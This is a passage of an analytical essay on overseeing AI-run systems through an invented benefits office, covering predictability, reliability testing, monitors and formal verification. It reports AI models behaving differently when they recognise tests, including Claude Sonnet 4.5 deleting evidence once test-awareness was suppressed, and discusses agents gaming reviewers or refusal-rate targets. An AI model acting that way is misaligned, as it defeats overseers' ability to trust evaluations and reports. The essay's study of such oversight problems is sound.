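The rest of the row stays as confusing as before. In a longer account two years later, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells in the starting row without changing the colour of any block. The effects spread through the automaton without limit, yet the summary remained the same at every step. The summary is therefore useful for forecasting solid black stretches, but it would not help if the danger were some pattern among the other cells.

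Rule 110 is a more extreme case. Mathematicians have proved that it can carry out any computation, which makes it irreducible. But Israeli and Goldenfeld found a perfectly predictable summary of it, though they admit that the summary is trivial. The rule can never produce the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so an observer who asks only whether a block has that pattern can answer "no" at every step after the start.

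Their results are strong evidence against the idea that a system with no shortcut must be unpredictable in every respect. They also estimated that almost every automaton has some valid summary at a large enough scale, but one of the two main tests behind that estimate included summaries that were as empty as the one for rule 110. The office also differs from these automata, because its agents have memories, read shared files and deal with the public, while each cell in an automaton follows one fixed rule and responds only to its neighbours.

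The most important lesson for oversight is probably that an overseer's choice of summary is limited. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice is partly subjective, but that the system determines which summaries are valid and an observer can pick only from those. An overseer may want to forecast how many people the office will treat unfairly and find that no closed description includes that number.

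### When a higher level runs on its own

It would help to know in advance which summaries are likely to be closed. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares a closed level to software. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on what each electron in the chip is doing.

One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule, picked at random, may cross to the other side. Suppose there are 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and the chosen molecule always crosses. The chance that the left side loses one is 30 in 40, whichever 30 they are. So an observer needs only the number on the left to forecast how that number will change, and simulating where each molecule is would not improve the forecast.

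The same can be true of agents. Rosas and colleagues describe a model of refugees moving between camps, in which a person's chance of leaving depends on the camp and not on the person. Under certain conditions, researchers can simulate just the number of people in each camp and get exactly the right statistics. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of camps, which is usually far smaller than the number of people.

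In both examples, the individuals are interchangeable. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proves more generally that if swapping certain parts doesn't change how a system behaves, then a summary that ignores which part is which will be closed. He tried this on a simulated network of 400 artificial neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Summaries based on these symmetries predicted their own later states much better than random summaries of the same size. So how good a short description is depends heavily on which details a person drops.

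Refused claimants may differ in how likely they are to reapply. If half of the disabled claimants who were refused apply again the following week, but only a tenth of the others do, the fair office will receive 1,800 repeat claims and the unfair one 5,000. Both offices refused 20% of claims, so an analyst can no longer predict the coming workload from the refusal rate alone. The rate stops being closed once the number of future claims depends on who was refused.

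The AI agents are closer to gas molecules. A thousand copies of one model with identical instructions could be nearly interchangeable, so counting them might be enough. The uniformity that helps here also lets one flaw appear in many files at once. The agents become less uniform when they get different roles or build up different memories.

Rosas and colleagues also prove that if knowing the lower-level detail would never improve a forecast of the summary, it would never give anyone more control over the summary either. For the gas, a person who wants to control the number of molecules on the left can set that number without considering which molecules they move.

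That seems to conflict with the example of the medical agent, where a perfectly predictable refusal rate was useless for choosing a lever. But the result from Rosas and colleagues guarantees what will happen under an intervention only if the model includes everything relevant, so that its probabilities still hold when somebody intervenes. The forecasts of the refusal rate were based only on the office's usual states, with the medical agent switched on, so they could not show what would happen with it off. In theory, one good description can be used both to forecast and to choose levers, but an office that has tested its forecasts still has to test what its levers do.

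*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an input that predictably changes a system's decision. In an invented clinic, a score decides whether a patient with chest pain sees a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) adds 1, and being over 65 adds 0.5. A clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. A patient needs at least 2 points to get a same-day appointment. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5, so the nurse knows that a raised troponin result will bring the score to 2.5 and get the patient an appointment.

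The clinic then tries a chatbot. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture. Its reasons sound sensible, but staff can't use them to predict the effect of any single change. In terms of the formal test, the chatbot's explanation, unlike the score, doesn't give them a rule fₐ for each lever.

### Following the chain down to the parts

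To understand a system mechanistically, an overseer needs more than one good top-level summary. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) draws on the philosophy of science to set out what a mechanistic explanation involves. (XAI stands for "explainable AI".) Researchers divide the system into parts and operations, find out which part performs which operation, and may then reassemble the pieces into a working model. Each part can have its own mechanism, so one explanation can contain others. The explanations stop at whatever level the people concerned can take for granted, which need not be the level of physics.

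In the benefits office, a chain might run from the numbers in a network to the concepts they represent, then to an agent's decision, to a stage of the process, and finally to the director's figures. If every link is closed, so is the whole chain. With two links, for example, where t₁ and f₁ belong to the lower summary and t₂ and f₂ to the one above it:

t₂(t₁(F(x))) = t₂(f₁(t₁(x))) = f₂(t₂(t₁(x)))

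The first step uses the lower link and the second step uses the upper one. This is the best mathematical argument for layers, because different specialists can check different links and nobody has to hold the whole chain in mind. But errors can build up across the links. If each of four links is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time.

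In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) provide a theory for testing the lowest links, which are inside a neural network. They point out that engineers in one sense already know everything about a network, because they can read every number in it. But engineers lack a simple account of the network in human terms, and some assurance that the account is faithful rather than merely plausible.

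One of the tests they describe swaps values between two runs. Suppose engineers believe that an agent first checks whether a claimant's savings are over the limit, stores the answer in a certain part of the network, and then refuses the claim if the savings are too high. They run the agent on Anna, whose savings are over the limit, and record what that part contains. Then they run it on Ben, who qualifies, but replace the contents of that part with those from Anna's run. If their account is right, the agent should now refuse Ben. If it still approves him, the account is wrong about that part. By repeating this for many pairs of claimants, the engineers can measure how often the simple account correctly predicts the agent's decision.

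Geiger and colleagues are optimistic about this approach partly because networks are easy to experiment on. Engineers can read and change any number in a network exactly, whereas nobody can set every molecule of the atmosphere or every price in an economy. This advantage doesn't extend to anything outside the network. The office can rerun an agent on Ben's file a thousand times with different contents, but it can't repeat Ben's own response, since he may by now have given up on benefits and borrowed money from a cousin.

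Pafla and colleagues also worry that a simplified model of a language model may contain the researchers' own concepts. Somebody has to label the network's patterns to make it readable, and the label "savings over the limit" may only roughly match what the network is tracking. The network might instead respond to large round numbers anywhere in the file. A swap test can reveal the mistake, but only if the engineers include a claimant with large round numbers and small savings.

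### Rare cases

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes two objections to looking for a short explanation of a large model. The first is that the explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. The numbers in an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

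This argument is persuasive against a short description that reproduces all of a model's behaviour, but less so against one that answers a single question. The rule about solid black stretches, for example, fits in one sentence however many cells the row contains, because it leaves out everything else that happens there.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a simplified description tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, which no simple rule covers. AI Frontiers quotes Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who warns that looking for explanations leads people to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

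High accuracy gives little protection against this. Suppose a simplified description of the benefits agents matches their real decisions on 9,990 of the day's 10,000 claims, making it 99.9% accurate. If the agents make ten dangerous decisions that day, those could be the ten that the description gets wrong, and a reviewer who relied on it would miss them all.

AI Frontiers concludes that researchers should study AI from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. That may be good advice for prediction. But a top-down description is also a compression and can lose rare cases just as easily, as a map of the average wind over a whole country would fail to show a tornado.

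The formal test suggests a partial solution. To detect danger, a summary only has to preserve the difference between dangerous and safe cases, not every unusual case. In principle, one warning light is enough. The office could have software check its files for a disability benefit stopped without a caseworker's signature and turn on the light if it finds one. The light would reveal even a single such case while leaving out almost everything else about the office. But like the database's block on unsigned stop orders, this works only for dangers that somebody can define in advance, and the software has to check all 10,000 files, not just a sample.

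### When the system adapts to the summary

Using a summary of an AI-run system can change how the system behaves, whereas counting black blocks in rule 146 has no effect on the cells. If the agents, or the people who adjust them, have a reason to care about the summary, then using it changes F, and a rule f that matched the old system may not match the new one. The Lucas critique is the same point applied to economic policy.

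Suppose the minister decides that a 20% refusal rate is too high and tells the office to cut it to 15%. Engineers adjust the agents until they meet the target. The agents now refuse 7,500 claims a week instead of 10,000 and mark the other 2,500 as "awaiting documents", so the same 10,000 people still get no money. This can happen without any agent intending to deceive, because the engineers kept whichever settings produced a 15% refusal rate.

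All three tests that overseers might have run on the old refusal rate are now out of date. The forecast was for a system that refused people openly. A change that used to reduce refusals may now only lengthen the queue. A low rate, which used to be mildly reassuring, can now occur while thousands of people wait for a decision that will never come.

One response is to treat the reaction as part of the system, so that x includes the target and the engineers trying to meet it. The test stays the same, but f must now be a rule about how people and agents respond to measurement, which is much harder to find than a rule about claims. It is usually easier to choose a figure that is difficult to improve without improving what it measures. For example, the office could use the bank's records, rather than the agents' labels, to count the applicants who have received no money after four weeks. It would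 still have to repeat its tests after each change to the agents or their targets.

### What the theory allows for each target

A simplified description is most likely to succeed at prediction. Even when there is no shortcut for working out everything a system will do, some feature of it often follows a simple rule. An analyst can test whether a figure is predictable by forecasting it and comparing the forecast with the result, but the predictable figures may not be the ones people need.

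Intervention requires a separate test for each lever, but overseers have a limited number of levers. With ten levers, the office could try each in turn on a copy of the system that runs on old claims. Testing every combination would be much harder, because there are 1,023 ways to pull one or more of ten levers. An office that wants reliable control therefore has a reason to keep the number of levers small and have its staff use them one at a time.

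Layers of description can make danger harder to detect. If one layer describes a dangerous state and a safe one the same way, no one can tell them apart from the layers above. For example, if the agents that read documents report "identity check failed" without the reason, a director can't learn from the higher-level reports that the failures all involve foreign birth certificates. It is therefore risky to build alarms from the summaries that managers use for planning. An alarm has to draw on the lowest level at which the difference still shows, even if the director sees only a single warning light.

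Mechanistic understanding is the most demanding kind, because every step in the explanation has to be correct. If such an explanation exists, Deutsch is probably right that people could learn to follow it, given enough time and good tools. But only some systems are nearly decomposable, and no theorem guarantees that training will produce a network that is.

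## Predicting what the system will do

Overseers can often predict what an AI-run system will do without knowing how it works inside. They can look at its past behavior, ask what its agents are trying to achieve, or run it on test cases. Each method works only within limits, and an overseer who doesn't know those limits may trust a forecast that has no basis.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the benefits office has never cut off a claimant who had no other income. The director wants to know how rare that failure must be, given that record.

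Let p be the chance that any one decision is a failure of this kind, and assume for now that it is the same for every decision and that failures are independent. The chance of n clean decisions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck that comes up one time in 20, so the largest p that still fits the record is the solution to:

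(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n decisions without a failure, the office can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the office needs 3 million decisions without a failure, which takes 300 days at 10,000 a day. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4.7 million decisions in total.

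The 300-day figure holds only if somebody checks every decision. At 500 decisions a day, the office's reviewers would need 6,000 working days, or about 24 years, to check them all. The office could count appeals instead, but some people who lose their benefit never appeal.

The assumption of independence can also fail. A flaw that matters only when parliament changes the eligibility rules will not show up in a year when the rules stay the same, however many claims the agents decide. Three million decisions made under the same rules are therefore closer to one test than to 3 million independent tests.

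The count starts again when the system or its environment changes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use a reliability figure from one environment to work out the figure for another. A recession that brings in thousands of self-employed claimants is a new environment for the benefits agents. A new version of the model is a new system, even if its developer meant only to fix a fault, because the fix can introduce a worse one.

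The record of earlier versions gives the office only limited evidence about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a developer's previous n products all met the required standard, and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good versions in a row, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short, which is a substantial risk.

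### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than one failure in a million. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft computer whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A computer that just meets that standard will fail about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years on average.

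Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the common ones appear first and the rare ones stay hidden. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

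They give a general rule for an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program and watches it run for a time T without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). So after 300 days without a failure, the benefits office has only an even chance of another 300, and can be 95% sure of only about the next 16. Anybody who is much more confident than that must have other evidence, such as a simple design or a proof.

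Butler and Finelli note an exception to this argument, which is that testing becomes feasible for a system that handles inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years shrink to about 16 months. The exception partly applies to the office's benefits agents, because they could work through years of old claims in a few days. But somebody has to know the right answer to each old claim, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers often takes longer than producing them.

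### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are probably the best example of people judging a complex AI system by its results. Almost nobody outside the company can explain why a Waymo taxi brakes when it does. But Waymo's taxis have driven enough miles that their crash rate is in itself good evidence of how safely they drive.

In September 2026 Waymo published crash figures for the more than 270 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The 95% reduction means about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

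Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but an independent study supports them. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, analyzed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers excluded duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer that caused injuries.

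Waymo's safety record has also carried over to at least one newer city. In Atlanta, its cars had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also reports 100% fewer serious crashes there, but this is much weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

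Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare them. Even if its cars had never had a fatal crash, one could conclude from the rule of three only that their rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the American average for human drivers.

The averages also hid a specific fault. In Austin, Waymo's cars had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and no serious ones. Yet Education Week (2026) reports that by January 2026 the city's school district had documented 23 cases of the cars illegally passing school buses, and that these continued after a software update meant to stop them. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is investigating. Passing a stopped bus without hitting a child doesn't add to any crash rate, though parents could reasonably care about it.

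Hundreds of millions of good miles on city streets gave Waymo little warning of how its cars would fail on freeways. Its safety comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven too little on freeways. In the autumn of 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 11 times in six weeks, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. One tried to get around a police roadblock. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo stopped all freeway trips until it could fix the problem.

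Before each release, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough to launch by using a safety case, a structured argument backed by simulations, tests and engineering analysis. The driving record only became available after launch. It confirmed the decision, but it combines miles from many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

A benefits office would find it harder to build such a record. Crashes are difficult to miss, and police and insurers have counted them for decades, so there is a human crash rate for comparison. A wrongful refusal looks just like a correct one until somebody reads the file, and few offices know how often their human staff wrongly refused claims. The office does have the advantage of knowing exactly how many decisions its agents make, whereas IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other driverless-car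 companies don't publish their mileage.

### Predicting from goals

A record of past behavior doesn't help us predict what will happen in a situation that has never come up. People usually predict each other's behavior in new situations by considering what the other person wants. For example, we can predict that a commuter whose train is cancelled will look for a bus, even if we have never seen them in a station.

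The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe from the information it has, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from physics and with predicting from a thing's design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it was set for. The system only has to behave as if it had goals, and doesn't need to be conscious.

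One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. A beginner playing a modern chess engine can be almost certain of losing, but has no idea what the engine's tenth move will be. If the beginner could predict every move, they could play as well as the engine. The outcome is easier to predict than the moves because the engine will play towards a win from whatever position the beginner creates. In terms of the formal test for prediction, "who wins" is a summary that people can forecast without knowing the state of the board.

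This approach is attractive for overseers because it works better as the system becomes more capable, but it works only if they know the system's actual goal. In one variant of chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. If an engine is playing that variant, an onlooker who assumes ordinary chess will expect it to defend its queen and will instead see it give the queen away. The onlooker would be wrong more often if the engine were stronger.

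The benefits office could easily be wrong about its agents' goal. Suppose engineers tuned the agents by rewarding decisions that human reviewers let stand. The agents may have learned to decide claims correctly, or they may have learned to make decisions that reviewers won't overturn. If reviewers choose files at random, both goals lead to much the same behaviour. But if reviewers always read claims worth more than €10,000 and seldom read the rest, an agent with the second goal has no reason to take care over a claim for €300.

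To learn which goal explains the agents' behaviour, the office has to find a situation where the two goals predict different things, because both predict the behaviour seen so far. It could have reviewers read 500 small claims, without changing anything the agents could notice, and compare the error rate with the rate for large claims. A big gap would be evidence against the explanation that the agents aim to decide correctly, though it could have other causes, such as poorer paperwork on small claims. If there is no gap, the director has somewhat better grounds for trusting predictions based on that goal.

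The observer also needs to identify the system's beliefs correctly. The agents' long search in the AI Village made sense only to someone who knew they believed the contact list existed.

A whole office may also have no goal that anyone can usefully attribute to it. Shen and colleagues tested some teams whose behavior an observer would have mispredicted by attributing a single agent's values to the team. This problem is probably common in AI-run systems.

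### Guessing from a few cases

Most people who work with an AI system predict its behavior less formally. They see it get some things right and others wrong, and form an impression of where they can trust it. This works well with human colleagues, because somebody who can work through a complicated disability claim can almost certainly add up a rent bill.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people making this kind of judgement about language models, across 79 types of task. People generalised consistently enough for software to predict their conclusions, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the cases where people chose to use them. Presumably the more capable models'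 good answers led people to trust them on questions they still got wrong.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the size of the effect will have changed since, but the distinction behind it still applies. If an office's reviewers skip the claims they think are easy for the agents, measuring accuracy over all claims is the wrong test, because the errors nobody will catch are in the skipped claims.

People may do better with a narrower tool, as some of the experts who checked the AI grader did. The benefits office could find out how well its reviewers predict the agents' work by asking them to write down, before they open a file, how likely the agents are to have got it right. After a few hundred files, the office would know whose forecasts to use.

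### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three counts each test case as a failure or a success and ignores how close the successes came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to contain.

A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so each input has its own probability of producing a given bad answer. Engineers can estimate that probability by running the input many times. For a specific answer, they can often calculate it directly, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Most inputs have a tiny probability, but a few have a much larger one, and those few account for much of the danger when a system handles millions of inputs.

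Jones and colleagues found that the largest probability in a batch tends to grow in a regular way as the batch gets bigger. Here is an invented example from the benefits office, where p is the chance that the agents wrongly stop a benefit:

| Number of claims | p for the riskiest claim | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 9 million | 16 |
| 100 | 1 in 3,000 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 55 | 4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 7 | 2 |

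The figure in the last column halves each time the number of claims grows tenfold. An analyst who has tested only 1,000 claims can extend the pattern to forecast that a normal day of 10,000 claims will include one with about a 1 in 7 chance of going wrong, even though the test may well have produced no failures.

In the experiments, such forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many inputs as the researchers had tested, and for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry. That is a big improvement on waiting for failures. But the method works only if somebody names the bad behaviour in advance, the pattern continues beyond the data, and real inputs resemble the test inputs. If fraudsters start looking for wording that confuses the agents, the riskiest claims will get riskier much faster than forecast.

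### When the model recognises the test

Any forecast based on tests is reliable only if the system behaves the same way outside them. Cars and calculators do, but recent language models sometimes detect that a situation looks artificial, which can affect their behavior.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's 2025 report on that model, describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. In one, it worked for a company, had been leaking the company's techniques to students, and got a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a trace. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that it might be in a test.

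The researchers then looked inside the model for patterns of activity linked to recognising tests, and suppressed them while it worked. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. The rate of misbehaviour was between 0 and 5% for most patterns, and the highest was 8 to 9%. In the scenario about the leak, the model had originally refused to touch the files, but with one of the patterns suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them.

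To check whether any interference with the model's workings might make it behave badly, the researchers disturbed ten random patterns equally strongly, and saw no misbehaviour. They couldn't rule out that the suppression had also damaged the model's reasoning somewhat. They also note that the model may not have been scheming, since noticing a test might remind it of its principles.

Sonnet 4.5's predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios with nothing suppressed. In a set of tests about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, whatever the researchers suppressed. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good scores came partly from real improvement and partly from recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception, could not rule out that recognising tests had also improved the model's results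 in its tests.

The most instructive result for an overseer is the 0 failures in 100 cases. By the rule of three, that puts the failure rate below 3% with 95% confidence, and the rate of 8 to 9% is well above that limit. The calculation was correct, but it applied to a model that usually suspected a test, and the overseer wanted to know about one that didn't. Running 10,000 more scenarios of the same kind would have made the limit tighter but no more relevant. Neither the zero nor the 8 to 9% estimates how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, where such temptations are rare.

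Since then, developers have repeatedly had to deal with models recognising tests. Anthropic left out the full results of one set of tests on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In an explanation quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the company said the model had recognised the scenarios so often that it didn't trust the results to represent the model's real behaviour. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use. So far the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

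A benefits office can avoid some of the problem by testing on real work. It could run new agents on live claims for a month and record their decisions without acting on them, while existing staff decide what to pay. Because the claims would be genuine, the agents would have little to suggest that they were being tested. But an ordinary month contains few of the strange cases that the director most wants to know about. To see how the agents handle a forged court order or an instruction to hide an error from auditors, the office would have to invent a case, which the agents could more easily recognise as a test.

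### Averages, outcomes and worst cases

Overseers can rely most on predictions of averages. If the agents get 2% of claims wrong, reviewers who check 500 random files a day will find about 10 errors daily, or 200 in a month of 20 working days. Chance alone would rarely move the monthly figure outside the range from 1.7% to 2.3%. The office can budget for that many corrections and staff its appeals desk accordingly. It has to keep sampling, since an average from March may not hold for a new model in June.

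A prediction about outcomes can hold in situations that no record covers. For example, the office might predict that the agents will clear the backlog by Christmas whatever goes wrong. Such a prediction deserves trust only to the extent that the office has looked for cases where a different goal would have led the agents to behave differently. Predicting that the agents will process claims quickly is usually safer than predicting that they will process them fairly, because speed is easy to see and engineers have almost certainly rewarded it.

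None of these methods gives an overseer much basis for predicting the worst case, which may come from an undiscovered flaw, a goal that nobody guessed, or a situation that nobody tested. The director can still make a firm prediction about it by limiting what the agents are able to do. Suppose the payments database, which blocks unsigned stop orders, were changed to allow 50 a day. Nobody knows how likely the agents are to try to stop 10,000 people's benefits in one morning, but if they did, 9,950 of those people would still be paid, provided the database worked as its programmers had proved it would.

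## Detecting dangerous failures

A cap of 50 stop orders a day limits the harm the benefits agents can do, but 50 people a day could still wrongly lose their income until somebody noticed.

### From alarm to diagnosis

Engineers who look after aircraft, power stations and chemical plants search for faults in three steps. Detection means establishing that something is wrong, isolation means finding the faulty part, and identification means working out what the fault is and how serious it is. Each step takes more knowledge of the system than the one before.

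Suppose a water tank has one inlet pipe and one outlet pipe. An engineer calculates from the usual flows that the water should be two metres deep at noon, but the gauge shows 1.8 metres. The engineer can detect this fault with just one gauge and an idea of normal behaviour. But the tank could be leaking, the inlet valve could be stuck half shut, or the gauge could be wrong. To isolate the fault, the engineer needs meters on both pipes and has to know how each fault would change the readings. If both flows are normal and a dipstick agrees with the gauge, the tank is leaking. To identify the leak, the engineer has to estimate the size of the hole and work out whether it is growing, which requires knowing how fast water escapes through a hole at a given depth.

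An analyst in the benefits office who sees underpayment complaints double in a week has detected a problem just by counting. To isolate it, the analyst has to know which stages a claim passes through and compare the records after each one. Suppose the agent that reads documents recorded the right rents, but the agent that works out payments produced the wrong sums. An engineer then identifies the fault in the payment agent, which has been treating weekly rents as monthly ones. Human staff can take over the calculations once the analyst has isolated the problem, without waiting for the engineer.

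Detection still requires a standard for what counts as dangerous. The engineer at the tank got one by calculating the proper depth. The analyst relied on complaints, which miss the failures that people don't report. If the agents overpaid thousands of claimants by €400 a month, few would complain, though many could end up in debt when the office asked for the money back.

### One dangerous decision a day

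Suppose the office calls a decision dangerous if it leaves a person who is entitled to benefits with no income. The agents make 10,000 decisions a day, one of them dangerous, and the reviewers check 500 of these at random. Each day's sample has a 5% chance of including the dangerous decision, so it takes 20 days on average before the reviewers even open such a file. By then about 20 people have lost their income. There is a 36% chance that the reviewers draw no dangerous decision in 20 days, and the office would have to wait 59 days to be 95% sure of having drawn at least one.

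Now suppose the office installs an automatic monitor, which examines every decision and flags the suspicious ones. It flags 90% of dangerous decisions and 1% of good ones, so the expected number of flags a day is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 101

On average, fewer than one of these flags marks a dangerous decision. But four reviewers can read 101 files in a day, so a dangerous decision now has a 90% chance of reaching a human the same day, up from 5%.

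A reviewer must then recognise the flagged failure. If 90% of dangerous decisions are flagged and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the office catches 63% of its dangerous decisions. It waits about a day and a half on average for the first catch, compared with 29 days if the same reviewers checked decisions at random.

The monitor changes where understanding is most useful. With random checks alone, even perfect reviewers would catch only 5% of dangerous decisions, because they would never see the rest. With the monitor, improving the reviewers' recognition from 70% to 90% raises the share caught from 63% to 81%, while improving the monitor from 90% to 99% raises it only to 69%. So the office should probably spend its next training budget on helping reviewers tell a dangerous file from a merely unusual one.

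Reviewers will find this hard to do well, because each of the four sees only about one real failure every four or five working days, among more than a hundred false alarms. A reviewer who cleared every flag without reading it would be right 99% of the time. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of how scientists in a computational biology laboratory supervise AI agents, argues that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. The paper also points out that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

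A more sensitive monitor can make oversight worse. Suppose engineers adjust it to flag 99% of dangerous decisions, but it then also flags 10% of good ones. That makes about 1,001 flags a day, twice as many as all 20 reviewers can read. Unless the monitor can rank its flags by urgency, the office will catch only 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 35%, of dangerous decisions.

The office also needs to know whether the monitor flags 90% of dangerous decisions, and random checks are a slow way to find out. The monitor misses one dangerous decision every ten days. If the other 16 reviewers check about 400 unflagged files a day, they will open one of these roughly once every 250 days. Planting known errors is much faster, but it tests the monitor only on dangers that somebody has already imagined. Complaints and appeals may reveal others, so the office should read them even when the monitor flags nothing.

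### Checking a result without following the work

Recognising a failure is much easier when people can check a result without knowing how it was produced. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking for repeated digits, even if they couldn't have solved it.

Mathematicians now do this with proofs too long for anyone to follow. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison, they took 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 700 years to read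 it all.

People can know that the proof is correct without reading it. An AI model spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and checking it. Lean requires every definition and step to be precise enough that a small program, the kernel, can check whether each step follows from earlier ones. The check is the same whether one person or 10,000 agents wrote the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics.

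People do have to understand what the proof establishes. The official version of the problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. OpenAI's proof establishes the two that allow a smooth outside force on the fluid. A reader who missed that condition might wrongly think the agents had shown a fluid breaking down without such a force.

Translating a question into Lean can also go wrong. In a January discussion (Lean community, 2026), Tomas Skrivan thought an earlier attempt to state the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean was incorrect. He remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated, and asked whether experts had checked it. Lean's kernel can confirm a proof even if the statement it proves is the wrong one. A commenter on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) made the same point about commercial uses, where formal checking can't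 show that somebody "wrote down the right thing". But the commenter also expects that making proofs easier to produce will help, because people can revise a statement and try again more often.

The benefits office could run into this problem with its block on unsigned stop orders. Programmers might prove that the database never stops a disabled person's benefit without a caseworker's signature, then find that the agents have cut somebody's payment to one cent. The proof would be correct, because one cent is still a payment. The programmers should also have written a statement about large reductions.

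Most social decisions can't be expressed as a statement that a machine could check. Many countries pay a couple less in benefits than two single people, so an office may have to decide whether two claimants who share a flat are a couple. Caseworkers consider whether the two share money, how they divide the housework and how they describe each other to friends, and reasonable caseworkers can disagree. Software can prove that a payment follows from the rules for couples, but not that the claimants are a couple.

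The office could adopt a rule that is easier to check, such as treating any two adults at one address as a couple. A machine could then verify every decision, but the rule would also cut the payments of siblings and flatmates. Rules like "nobody with savings above the limit may receive this benefit" are easier to formalise, but a proof that the rule was followed still depends on the bank statement being genuine, and it cannot show whether the limit is fair.

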